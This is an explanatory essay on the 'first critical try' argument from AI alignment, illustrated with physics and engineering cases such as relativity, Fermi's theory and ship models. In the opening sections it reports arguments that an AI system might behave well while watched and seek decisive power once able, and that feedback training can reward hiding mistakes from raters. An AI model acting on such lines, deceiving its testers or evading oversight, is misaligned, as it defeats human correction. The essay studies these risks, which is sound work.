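# Getting scientific theories right on the first critical try: why some technologies cannot be debugged through repeated failure

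## What the argument says and what its terms mean

A critical try is an action that relies on an assumption which, if false, would cause a failure too severe to recover from. The first critical try is the first such action in new conditions, taken before anyone has seen how the system behaves there. The phrase comes from the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where it usually means the first time that people run a system powerful enough to overpower them, but the problem predates AI and arises in other fields. Engineers mostly make things reliable by building a machine, watching it fail, working out why and building a better one. Some projects do not allow this. Engineers cannot bring a space probe back from Mars to replace a valve, and the physicists who set off the first atomic bomb had to be right beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. In such cases, people depend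 on a theory that they have been able to check only under other conditions.

Nate Soares gave the argument its present form in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The piece is about alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. But little of the reasoning depends on AI, and it is easier to follow if we start with what trial and error needs in order to work.

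### What it takes to learn from a failure

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes the ordinary method of most technical fields as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again until it works. Each round depends on several conditions.

- The failure happens during testing, and does not wait until the thing is in use.
- Somebody notices it.
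- The people doing the work survive it, with enough money and equipment to go on.
- Somebody works out the cause.
- The correction comes in time for the next attempt.
- The next attempt resembles the test closely enough for the correction to hold.

A learnable failure is one that people notice, survive and understand in time to correct the next attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) gives the everyday example of an engineer who builds another toaster if the first design has a flaw. An unlearnable failure is one that people cannot use to correct a later attempt, because it stays hidden, comes too late or makes further attempts impossible. Yudkowsky's example is an important conversation that goes badly. The speaker may see at once which remark did the damage, but cannot have the conversation again.

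Researchers who study organisations have produced a similar list by asking which failures are worth having. According to a summary by Psych Safety, the scholar Sim Sitkin proposed five criteria for an "intelligent" failure. The action was planned, its outcome was uncertain, the failure is modest in scale, people respond to it quickly, and the field is familiar enough for them to learn from it. A first critical try lacks the modest scale and the familiar field.

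The strongest defence of trial and error predates the AI debate. In the spring of 1979, just after the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania broke down, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to argue against the lesson many people were drawing from the accident. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argued that people cannot learn without error. A rule forbidding any trial without a guarantee against error would stop nuclear power and most other new things, and would have stopped the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and the fewer trials people make, the more mistakes they leave uncorrected. Wildavsky wanted societies to rely more on resilience, the capacity to overcome trouble after it occurs, and less on anticipating every evil. For energy policy, that meant keeping several sources going so that no single failure could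 do too much harm.

In the same letter, Wildavsky writes, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," which describes the critical try precisely. He was warning that a society would ruin itself if it tried to use theory to guard against every evil people can imagine, since these are endless compared with the ones that have happened. This is a fair objection to treating every new technology as a critical try, but it has less force where failure really would be beyond recovery. Resilience suits a reactor accident that leaves the country and its other power stations standing, but it cannot help if the failure removes the people who were supposed to respond.

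### Soares's premises

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, introduced the phrase "first critical try" in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the passage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, which will not kill them if something goes wrong, but he argues that a bad enough error with a stronger system would leave nobody to learn from it. He thought humanity would need about a hundred years to find out which of its ideas worked if it had unlimited retries.

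Soares took up the phrase the following year as the last of three obstacles to alignment. The other two are that research on controlling AI systems tends to make them more capable as well, and that officials would struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones. Even a field that had overcome both would still have to act on its theory at some point. In numbered form the reasoning is this:

1. Researchers can test their theory only in one regime, a range of conditions (of energy, speed, size, duration or capability) within which the same effects dominate.
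2. To get the result they want, they must rely on the theory in a different regime.
3. Nobody can undo a failure there.
4. The decision to go ahead therefore rests on how well the first regime represents the second.

For AI, Soares puts the boundary at the point where a system can do scientific and technical work on its own and could use that ability to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the planet. Before that point, developers are observing a system that cannot gain such an advantage.

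Soares explains the difference with the example of Bob, whom the citizens of a country are thinking of making their dictator. As a precaution, they first make him mock dictator of his town to see whether he abuses the position, and he behaves well. This is weak evidence that he would behave well as the real dictator, because his options would be different. In the town, his neighbours are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job, whereas as the country's dictator he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election.

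The citizens might try to make the test more realistic by convincing Bob that he already commands the army. Soares considers the equivalent for AI, in which developers could read the system's internal states, or feed it false inputs so that it thinks it is in a position to betray them. But they would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether its state during the simulation matches its state in the real situation. If the theory is wrong, the simulation may be wrong in the same place, and the developers would not notice. A more realistic test narrows the gap between the regimes, but it still depends on the theory.

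Transfer is the degree to which what people learn in one regime holds in another. Two things threaten it in Bob's case. His circumstances change, and he also knows that people are watching him and has a reason to behave while they do. Soares's other analogy, Newtonian mechanics, involves only a change of circumstances. The theory works very well at ordinary speeds and fails near the speed of light, but Mercury moves the same way whether or not an astronomer is looking. Evidence from physics and engineering therefore bears on how well theories hold under new conditions, and is much less informative about a test subject with something to gain by passing.

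Soares adds that worrying about this obstacle is "something of a luxury", because no theory of cognition yet predicts even the laboratory results accurately. Once one does, he advises attempting the least demanding task that would be enough, so as to extrapolate from the theory as little as possible.

### Other ways to lose the loop

The loop of trial and error requires people to survive their failures, and a failure on a critical try breaks the loop because they don't. Wentworth was more interested in less dramatic ways the loop can break. He observes that AI researchers usually worry about a sudden jump in capability or a system that deceives its testers, and he set out to describe failures that require neither.

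In Wentworth's simplest case, the people running the loop reward changes that hide problems. A software executive who wants fewer errors pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the management dashboard. The developers soon find that the easiest way to earn the money is to stop the program from reporting its errors. The dashboard improves, but customers meet the same faults as before, and in time probably more, since nobody hears about the new ones. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model on the ratings, has the same defect. It fixes some problems but favours mistakes that the raters tend to overlook. He also considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that the species was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century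 abilities. This answer concedes a good deal, because it implies that hiding problems is usually survivable and becomes critical only when combined with enough power to do irreparable harm.

The loop also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a fusion generator cheap enough to build in a garage. The design works and the owner shares the plans, but nobody asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing can draw attention to a neglected question only if the trouble shows up in the tests. A warning may not help if the person who hears it can't judge whether it is true. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the product with coal and sulfur. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, another that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar, and the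 lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. He could follow the recipe to find out, but that would be dangerous because the mixture is explosive.

Feedback can also come slowly, and Wentworth's real example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but over years the lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive. No laboratory trial of the fuel would have revealed this, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large population. People learned of the harm only after decades of use. Leaded petrol was not a critical try in the full sense, because humanity survived it and found out. Wentworth accepts that something on its way to killing everyone would attract more notice. He worries that slow damage of this kind, on a larger scale, could make a catastrophe possible without anyone connecting the two, though he does not present this as likely.

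Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on projects that people can attempt only once separates three difficulties that people conflate when they use phrases like "one shot". Inaccessibility means that nobody can reach the system to repair it. For instance, a faulty software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars cut the only link through which engineers could have sent another. Novelty means that the conditions of use differ from everything people have tried before, as they did for the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. Ruin means that failure uses up whatever a second attempt would need. Yudkowsky takes the word from gambler's ruin, the mathematical term for what happens to a player who keeps betting everything and eventually has nothing left to bet.

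His example of ruin is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. French planners had studied the First World War closely, and the forts would have won the battles of that war. The planners left some gaps on purpose. One lay behind the Ardennes forest, which they expected to delay a German army for at least three days, and more probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. Some war games had suggested that the Germans might get through, but the high command ignored them. In May 1940 the German army crossed the forest quickly, under air cover, and France fell before it could apply what it had just learned. Experience was part of the trouble because it had made the generals confident in false beliefs.

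Yudkowsky regards it as a fallacy of composition to reply that a war consists of many battles and that an army can learn from losing one. Having many tries at the parts of an effort doesn't mean having many tries at the whole. A new shoe company gets many tries at designing a good running shoe, but usually only one at becoming a successful company before the money or the staff run out. Gradual change doesn't guarantee time to learn either. The German battalions came out of the forest one after another, and France could hardly rebuild its defences between the first and the second.

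The word "ruin" leaves open who is ruined. In the example, Britain survived the fall of France and fought on. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the loss of Mars Observer was final for a scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but that humanity was free to send another probe. Most one-attempt projects in history had outsiders who could study the failure, and the argument is most severe when a failure would leave no outsiders.

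### When a single try is worth worrying about

Such failures are called existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He concluded that people cannot manage these risks by trial and error, because they would have no opportunity to learn from the error. They have to foresee the threat and accept the cost of preventing it.

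Carlsmith agrees but points out that this settles little. On his definition, any action that someone takes on an assumption X is a critical try with respect to X if the action would lead to a critical failure were X false. Drinking from a newly bought bottle of water is then a critical try with respect to the assumption that the bottle contains no deadly poison, because a drinker who was wrong could not learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. Needing to succeed on the first try is not special in itself, either. A person who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs the first bottle to be harmless, but also needs every later bottle to be harmless.

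In Carlsmith's larger example, scientists run a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment somehow set off an eruption that killed all humans, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is true of every existential risk by definition. It should worry the scientists only if they have some reason to think an eruption is reasonably likely, and in the example all the evidence is against that.

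In a footnote he supposes instead that the evidence is murkier and the experimenters put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Going ahead would be unacceptable, but it need not be true that everyone dies unless they perform the experiment with special skill. The rock beneath them may make any way of doing it safe, without their knowing it. They have to judge correctly whether the assumption holds, and handling the apparatus more carefully will not help them do that. Bostrom had made a related point about the first atomic bomb. Physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people can only base decisions on the probabilities they have.

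Carlsmith distinguishes the claim that we cannot learn from a failure from the claim that we cannot learn enough beforehand. A severe enough failure makes the first claim true. The second is about whether what we learn beforehand carries over to the real attempt, and it can be false even when the first is true. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example of a complex technical feat that people got right on the first try. People generally manage such feats by working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. He thinks much of the concern about AI comes down to the second claim, which needs support beyond the severity of the failure.

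The distinction also guards against an optimistic error, which a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay illustrates with two people who paint for a living. One asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and the other replies that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky agree that people can learn something from safe tests. The question is how much people need to learn and how much of it they can learn this way.

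Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) study the same problem mathematically in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Learning algorithms often come with a guarantee that they will eventually do about as well as possible, but the paper notes that nearly all of this theory assumes that any error is recoverable. It gives the example of a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) has two options. One gives high reward forever and the other gives low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out by making the irreversible choice. Some definitions of success hide this problem by comparing the agent only with what was still achievable after its earlier choices. An agent stuck in Hell then counts as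 a success, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

Theorists avoid the impasse by making one of three kinds of assumption: that errors are recoverable, that the agent already knows something about what is safe, or that it can ask a mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the third kind in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They treat the payoff in each round as the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. A 99.9 per cent chance per round therefore leaves about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds. They prove that in general an algorithm must either consult the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

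The result changes when the agent can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. The 2025 paper assumes that it can, but less reliably as the situations grow less alike. The paper measures performance by regret, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both begin from the same state. Under this assumption and some standard ones, Plaut and colleagues construct an algorithm for which regret and the number of questions over *T* steps, each divided by *T*, approach zero as *T* grows. The agent comes to perform about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even though some errors are permanent.

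Irreversibility makes safe learning impossible only when no usable information is available from any other source. The proof relies on a mentor who can show the agent what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but when humanity as a whole enters a regime for the first time, no such mentor exists. Humanity must then rely on prior knowledge and on the resemblance between old conditions and new. Soares's premises lead to the same conclusion.

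Those premises do not yield a probability. If X is the assumption behind a critical try, the chance of disaster is the chance that X is false, given everything people have learned in safer conditions. Soares shows that the evidence about X has to come from those conditions and from theory. The strength of that evidence varies from case to case, from the bottle of water to the doubtful volcano. To reach a forecast, he adds that scientists and programmers know from experience that their theories of complicated systems often go wrong at first in a fundamentally new environment. Someone could accept this claim about frequency in general and doubt it in a particular case. A commenter on the post *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubts it and gives the trivial example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. A new regime may likewise turn out to be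 similar in the respects that matter. Newton's mechanics can illustrate either side. With the same record of successful tests behind them, engineers who knew no later physics could place a satellite in orbit but would miss a distant planet with a payload sent at close to the speed of light.

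## Why a theory can fit all its data and fail at a new scale

Newton's mechanics works for the satellite and fails for the fast probe because it leaves out an effect that grows with speed. In Newton's theory a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². In Einstein's special relativity of 1905 it has (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and γ stands for 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At speeds below *c*, Einstein's expression equals Newton's multiplied by a series:

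1 + ¾(*v*/*c*)² + ⅝(*v*/*c*)⁴ + …

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.7 kilometres a second, so *v*/*c* is about 0.0000257. At that speed, Newton's formula underestimates kinetic energy by about three quarters of (*v*/*c*)², or 5 parts in 10 billion. Each kilogram of the satellite has about 30 million joules of kinetic energy, so the error is about 0.015 joules. An engineer who supplied exactly the Newtonian energy would leave the satellite too slow by about 0.002 millimetres a second.

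Suppose the same engineer wants a probe to travel at 0.9*c*.

1. Newton's formula gives the energy as ½ × 0.9² × *mc*², or 0.405*mc*².
2. In reality that energy makes γ − 1 equal to 0.405, so γ is 1.405.
3. Then 1 − *v*²/*c*² is 1/1.405², or 0.507, and *v*²/*c*² is 0.493.
4. The square root gives a speed of about 0.70*c*.

At the planned speed of 0.9*c*, the probe would reach a planet ten light years away in eleven years. But reaching that speed takes 1.294*mc*² of energy, more than three times the Newtonian figure the engineer used. The probe would therefore fly more slowly and take more than fourteen years, and the planet would no longer be where the engineer had aimed.

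| Speed | How much more energy a body needs than Newton's formula gives |
|---|---|
| Satellite, 7.7 km/s | 5 parts in 10 billion |
| Mercury in its orbit, 47 km/s | 2 parts in 100 million |
| 0.1*c* | 0.8% |
| 0.5*c* | 24% |
| 0.9*c* | 220% |

Physicists could discover this without launching a probe, because the arithmetic is the same for an electron, which gains 0.405*mc*² when it crosses about 207,000 volts. They were already studying electrons at comparable speeds in the early 1900s, and found them harder to deflect than Newton's mechanics predicts. The accessible scale is the range of conditions in which people can test a theory or system and survive its failures. For electrons, that range extended nearly to the speed of light long before anyone could launch a spacecraft. The analogy with a critical try therefore holds only for someone who has no cheap substitute for the probe.

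### The warnings before relativity

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares lists the warning signs available to someone relying on Newton's theory: a small error in Mercury's predicted orbit, the constant speed of light, and the bending of starlight near the Sun during eclipses. He presents them as small anomalies in an enormous record of success.

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) lists the contributions to this movement in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree). Seen from Earth, the perihelion advances by 5,599.7 arcseconds a century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,026 of these. Venus contributes 278, Jupiter 154 and the Earth 90, and smaller effects bring the total to 5,557.2. The remainder is about 43 arcseconds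 a century, which would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer who reported the discrepancy in 1859, had already dealt with a similar one. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and he had calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Astronomers therefore looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. They never found it, and *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that it would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, enough to make it visible, perhaps since antiquity. The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. Mercury's predicted orbit matched observations if the force fell off as distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but Berche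 and Medina note that the same exponent made the predictions for other planets wrong.

The evidence from light was closer to the probe's problem because it concerned speed. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles and recombined them. If light moved at a fixed speed through a medium filling space, the Earth's motion should have altered the two travel times by about one part in 100 million. They found less than a twentieth of the effect they expected. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* calls the result a serious problem for Newtonian mechanics, but physicists could patch this too. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink slightly along their direction of travel, which would hide the effect and allow the medium to exist.

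Soares's eclipse example does not belong on the list, because someone who trusted Newton in 1900 had no record of starlight bending. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, his theory of gravity, and proposed three tests of it in 1916, according to UNLV's *mercury perihelion shift*, a university teaching page. One was the bending of starlight, which British expeditions measured at the eclipse of 1919. They got roughly the 1.75 arcseconds that Einstein had predicted for light grazing the Sun, twice what Newton's theory gives if light consists of ordinary particles. Astronomers looked for the effect because they already had the new theory.

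Astronomers could not be sure which anomaly in the planets' orbits mattered. The philosopher George Smith's *Closing the Loop* describes the evidence available to Simon Newcomb, the best-informed astronomer of the time. In 1895, working from 62,000 observations of the inner planets, Newcomb published four discrepancies that he could not remove. Mercury's perihelion was off by 29 times the probable error, a measure of the uncertainty in the data and constants. A drift in the orbit of Venus and another in that of Mars were each off by 3 times, and the shape of Mercury's orbit by 2. Mercury's perihelion stood out, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys doubted general relativity in the late 1910s partly because it did not explain the discrepancy in Venus's orbit. When another astronomer recalculated Venus's motion in the 1950s, that discrepancy vanished, for reasons he could not identify.

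Smith also lists thirteen sources of such discrepancies, from bad data to slightly wrong planetary masses, and only one is an error in the theory of gravity. In the three centuries after Newton's *Principia*, astronomers nearly always knew of at least one discrepancy, but only the one in Mercury's perihelion overturned the theory. Abandoning Newton's theory at every anomaly would have been wrong almost every time. Particle physics has a more recent example. The physics magazine Symmetry reports that in 2016 an unexpected bump in data from the Large Hadron Collider prompted nearly 500 papers on what new physics it might be, and that the bump disappeared with more data.

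Astronomers could therefore tell that something was wrong with Mercury's orbit, but not whether they had missed some matter or had the wrong law. Even the right diagnosis would not have led them directly to the error in the probe's energy calculation. A precursor is a smaller failure or anomaly that appears before the catastrophic one and has the same cause. The anomaly in Mercury's perihelion is only partly a precursor. According to a review that Berche and Medina quote, physicists working between 1906 and 1911 inferred that special relativity accounts for only a sixth of it. The rest depends on Einstein's theory of gravity. Hall's adjusted exponent, had it worked, would have removed the anomaly but left the energy calculation for a fast probe just as wrong.

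### How an omitted effect stays hidden

The physicist Lawrence Krauss, in Nautilus' *The Trouble with Theories of Everything*, writes that physicists know of no theory that makes contact with observation and is true at every scale. They have learned to work with this. An effective theory is one that physicists use within a limited range of scales, putting whatever happens outside that range into a few numbers that they measure. Its breakdown scale is the energy, speed or size at which the effects it leaves out become large. If *E* is the energy of an experiment and Λ the breakdown scale, the true result often has the form

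simple prediction × [1 + *a*₁(*E*/Λ) + *a*₂(*E*/Λ)² + …]

where the coefficients *a* are usually neither very large nor very small. The kinetic energy formula is a series of this type, with speed in place of energy and *c* as the breakdown scale. It contains only even powers, because a body has the same energy whichever way it moves.

If the first omitted term is the square and its coefficient is 1, the simple theory is wrong by one part in ten thousand at a hundredth of the breakdown scale Λ, by 1 per cent at a tenth, and by a quarter or more at half. Near Λ itself, adding corrections one at a time stops helping. Someone who had discovered the ¾(*v*/*c*)² term, but none of the later ones, would still give the 0.9*c* probe only half the energy it needs. *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations* (Sébastien Rivat, 2020) explains that the theory can no longer predict anything at the breakdown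 scale, because infinitely many terms matter equally there and nobody can measure all their coefficients.

The series also suggests how very precise experiments under safe conditions can give information about conditions that nobody has reached. If an experiment agrees with the simple theory to one part in a million, and the first omitted term is a square with a coefficient near 1, then the breakdown scale is at least about a thousand times the energy of the experiment. For example, *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) notes that the relativistic corrections to Mercury's orbit showed up once astronomers knew the orbit to about one part in 100 million, which is roughly the square of Mercury's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The inference fails if the coefficient happens to be tiny, or if the new effect doesn't grow as a power.

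Newton's equations contain no scale at which they break down. The formula ½*mv*² gives a sensible answer even for a probe travelling at ten times the speed of light. Rivat makes the same point about gravity. The only constants in Newton's law are the two masses and the gravitational constant, and no combination of these gives a distance at which the law should fail. Rivat distinguishes such theories, whose limits people discover only when the theories fail, from effective theories, whose structure includes a limiting scale. In the effective version of Newton's law, the force between two bodies a distance *r* apart has added terms in *r*₀/*r*, where *r*₀ is the limiting distance and has to be found by experiment.

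James Wells (2011) argues in *When effective theories predict* that astronomers who thought this way would not have been surprised by Mercury's anomaly and could have estimated its size in advance. A rough calculation supports this. The missing quantity, the speed of light, combines with the Sun's mass and the gravitational constant to give a length of about 3 kilometres, which is *r*₀. Dividing this by the size of Mercury's orbit, about 55 million kilometres, gives 5 parts in 100 million. If the perihelion advanced by that fraction of a full turn on each orbit, it would move 29 arcseconds a century. The true figure is one and a half times that.

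The ingredients were available early. Ole Rømer showed in 1676 that light has a finite speed, and in 1783 the English clergyman John Michell combined these quantities when he asked how large a star would have to be to hold back its own light. But neither man had a reason to think that the speed of light set a limit on Newton's mechanics, whereas Wells argues with the benefit of knowing that it does. If someone had guessed this, the guess would have been useful even without relativity. An engineer who suspects that Newton's mechanics fails somewhere near *c* doesn't know how much fuel to load, but does know not to rely entirely on the Newtonian figure.

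### A theory whose limit physicists could calculate

Sometimes a theory gives an impossible answer, which shows that people have applied it outside the range where it works. According to Symmetry, late nineteenth-century physics implied that the light from a hot object should rise towards infinite intensity at high frequencies. Max Planck began quantum theory by fixing this problem.

Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak force is a more precise case. It describes beta decay, in which a neutron inside an atomic nucleus turns into a proton and emits an electron and a neutrino, as four particles meeting at a single point. One measured number, the Fermi constant, sets the strength of the interaction. It is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ in units of 1/GeV², where a GeV is a little more than the energy equivalent of a hydrogen atom's mass. Because of those units, the effective strength of the force is the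 constant multiplied by the square of the energy. At the energies of beta decay, around a thousandth of a GeV, the product is about one part in 100 billion. It reaches 1 near 300 GeV, and above roughly that energy the theory gives probabilities that add up to more than 1.

Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022) use this figure of 300 GeV in *Bottoms Up*. *Higgs Physics* puts the limit at about 600 GeV, and *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) puts it at about 875 GeV. The estimates differ because physicists apply the test to different processes and in different ways. *Probing New Physics*, for instance, obtains 300 GeV from quantum corrections and 600 GeV from collisions.

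Fermi's theory actually fails at a much lower energy than the calculated limits. The four particles interact by exchanging a W boson, whose mass corresponds to about 80 GeV, rather than by meeting at a point. The resulting corrections grow as the square of the energy divided by the square of the W's mass, so they are too small to notice well below 80 GeV. They are about 1 per cent at 8 GeV and a third at 40 GeV, and near 80 GeV the theory is useless. That energy is roughly a quarter of the lowest calculated limit and less than a tenth of the highest. Low-energy experiments could not reveal this because they measure only the Fermi constant, which depends on the ratio between the W's mass and how strongly it interacts. A heavy particle that interacted strongly would have produced the same constant as a lighter one that interacted weakly, and the W turned out to be the lighter one. Such a limit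 gives the energy by which a theory must have failed, so physicists should expect it to fail at a lower energy.

*Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) raises the objection that the probabilities above 1 may come from the approximation, since physicists normally calculate only the largest contribution, and an exact solution of the theory would have to keep probabilities at or below 1. *High-energy behaviour of Fermi theory* (2025) adds up the corrections to all orders and finds that in some cases they do bring the probabilities back to 1 or below. The limit may therefore belong to the approximation rather than the theory, but physicists relied on that approximation in practice, and its results were still wrong above 80 GeV.

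### Thresholds

In all these examples the error grows steadily with speed or energy, so careful people could in principle watch it grow. A nuclear chain reaction behaves differently. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new splits each split causes.

If a reaction starts with 1,000 splits and *k* is 0.99, the next generation has 990, the one after that has 980, and by the thousandth generation the reaction has almost certainly died out. If *k* is 1.01, the thousandth generation has about 21 million splits and the number is still rising. In many reactors a generation takes roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, so the difference appears within a tenth of a second. Operators can control a reactor only because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent in uranium-235, emerges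 seconds later than the rest. They keep *k* so close to 1 that the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons.

The same equation describes both cases, so the theory still holds, but judging the next step by the results of the earlier ones fails. Someone who raised *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, and looked only at whether the reaction stopped, would see it stop every time.

Engineers can see a threshold coming if they measure the right quantity. If each split in a nuclear chain reaction causes *k* more on average, then below the threshold of *k* = 1 each initial split leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) splits in total, which is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. When Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added layers and could forecast when the pile would begin to sustain itself, because they knew from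 theory which quantity would grow without limit, and at what point. There is no such warning when the threshold belongs to a process that the calculation omits, like the lithium reaction that the designers of the 1954 bomb test Castle Bravo left out.

### Why small models mislead

When engineers cannot risk losing the real thing, they often test a small copy. Galileo explained in 1638 why this can go wrong. If a builder makes a structure ten times larger in every direction, its weight grows a thousandfold, because weight is proportional to volume, but the cross-section of its beams grows only a hundredfold. Each square centimetre of beam then carries ten times the load. A model that could bear five times its own weight would collapse under its own weight at ten times the size, even if the material is the same. The same law applies when bridge builders extend a proven design to a longer span.

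A builder who knows the square-cube law can allow for it. Ships are harder to scale because they lose energy both by making waves and by friction with the water, and these two effects change with size in conflicting ways. Waves behave alike on a model and a ship only if both have the same Froude number, which is speed divided by the square root of the product of length and gravitational acceleration. Friction behaves alike only if both have the same Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the liquid's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density).

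Suppose a ship 200 metres long travels at 10 metres a second, and testers build a model of it 8 metres long, one twenty-fifth of the size. To match the ship's Froude number, the model has to move at a fifth of the ship's speed, or 2 metres a second. To match its Reynolds number in water, the model has to move at twenty-five times the ship's speed, or 250 metres a second, which is close to the speed of an airliner, so no single speed matches both. Matching both at 2 metres a second would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density), but mercury's, one of the lowest of any liquid, is only about a ninth of water's.

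The naval engineer William Froude, who gave his name to the wave number, found a way round this in the 1870s. He ran his models at the speed that matched the waves, worked out the friction separately from experiments with towed planks, and added the wave drag and friction together. He then had a full-sized ship, HMS *Greyhound*, towed to check the answer. Shipbuilders still use a version of his method. It depends on a theory of which effects matter and how each changes with size, and Froude could confirm his theory at full scale on a ship that would survive if he was wrong. Without a full-scale test, a model is only as reliable a guide to the real attempt as the theory connecting them, and tests on the model alone can't show whether that theory is right.

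### Theories that nobody has thought of

All these corrections depend on someone knowing, or at least suspecting, what the theory leaves out. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists usually cannot know this. They often settle on a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered. Stanford found that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later generations accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories about as well as the ones they held. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. If earlier scientists were no less able than today's, today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has imagined.

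Newton's theory of gravity seems to be a clear example. Smith notes that throughout the two centuries when astronomers were testing it, a theory no one had yet discovered would have fit the observations just as well.

Philosophers who study effective theories accept the history but dispute what follows from it. Porter Williams takes this view in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (2017), and Rivat extends the approach to other parts of physics. Even a radically new theory must give nearly the same results as the old one at the scales where the old one has been successful, and physicists can represent any difference there by adding small terms to the old equations. Whatever the new theory is, these terms shrink as one moves away from the scale where the old theory breaks down. Williams, as Rivat quotes him, therefore considers the unknown physics of very short distances largely irrelevant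 to what the present theory describes at longer ones. Scientists can trust the theory at those longer distances without having imagined its successor.

Smith's history gives this some support. Newtonian astronomers discovered that Neptune disturbs Uranus and that tides slow the Earth's rotation and push the Moon outwards. These findings survived the change to Einstein's theory. The planetary calculations that Newcomb and his colleague George Hill made under Newton's law remained the official basis for predicting planets' positions almost everywhere until 1984, nearly seventy years after general relativity replaced Newton's law.

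Rivat admits the argument is far from a guarantee. *Challenges to Effective Realism* recounts the philosopher Laura Ruetsche's objection that the range of possible theories over which these philosophers generalise may not be comprehensive. They show that new physics hardly matters at long distances if it belongs to the family of theories their methods cover, but somebody might one day think of a theory outside that family. This is Stanford's problem again, applied to a family of theories instead of a single one. It is less troubling here, because the old theory's successful predictions stand even if every explanation of them changes.

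This reply does not, however, justify relying on a theory for a critical try at a new scale. Williams and Rivat defend trust in a theory within its known domain, and Rivat says there is good reason to expect it to fail beyond the breakdown scale. They therefore disagree with Stanford about trusting a theory within its known domain but share his doubts about trusting it beyond that.

### Choosing tasks inside the tested domain

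This reply fits Soares's advice to attempt the least demanding task that would do, which he illustrates with the satellite. An engineer who knew no relativity could still have been confident of reaching orbit with Newton's mechanics. Astronomers had already tested Newton's laws on planets moving at about 5 to 47 kilometres a second, and a satellite's 7.7 lies inside that range. A probe at 0.9*c* would be travelling more than 5,000 times as fast as Mercury. The engineer needs to know only the speeds at which the theory has already worked.

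Whether Newton's laws are accurate enough depends on the question as well as the speed. They predict the orbits of navigation satellites well enough, but relativity makes the satellites' clocks run fast by about 38 millionths of a second a day compared with clocks on the ground. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so a navigation system that ignored the effect would soon be useless.

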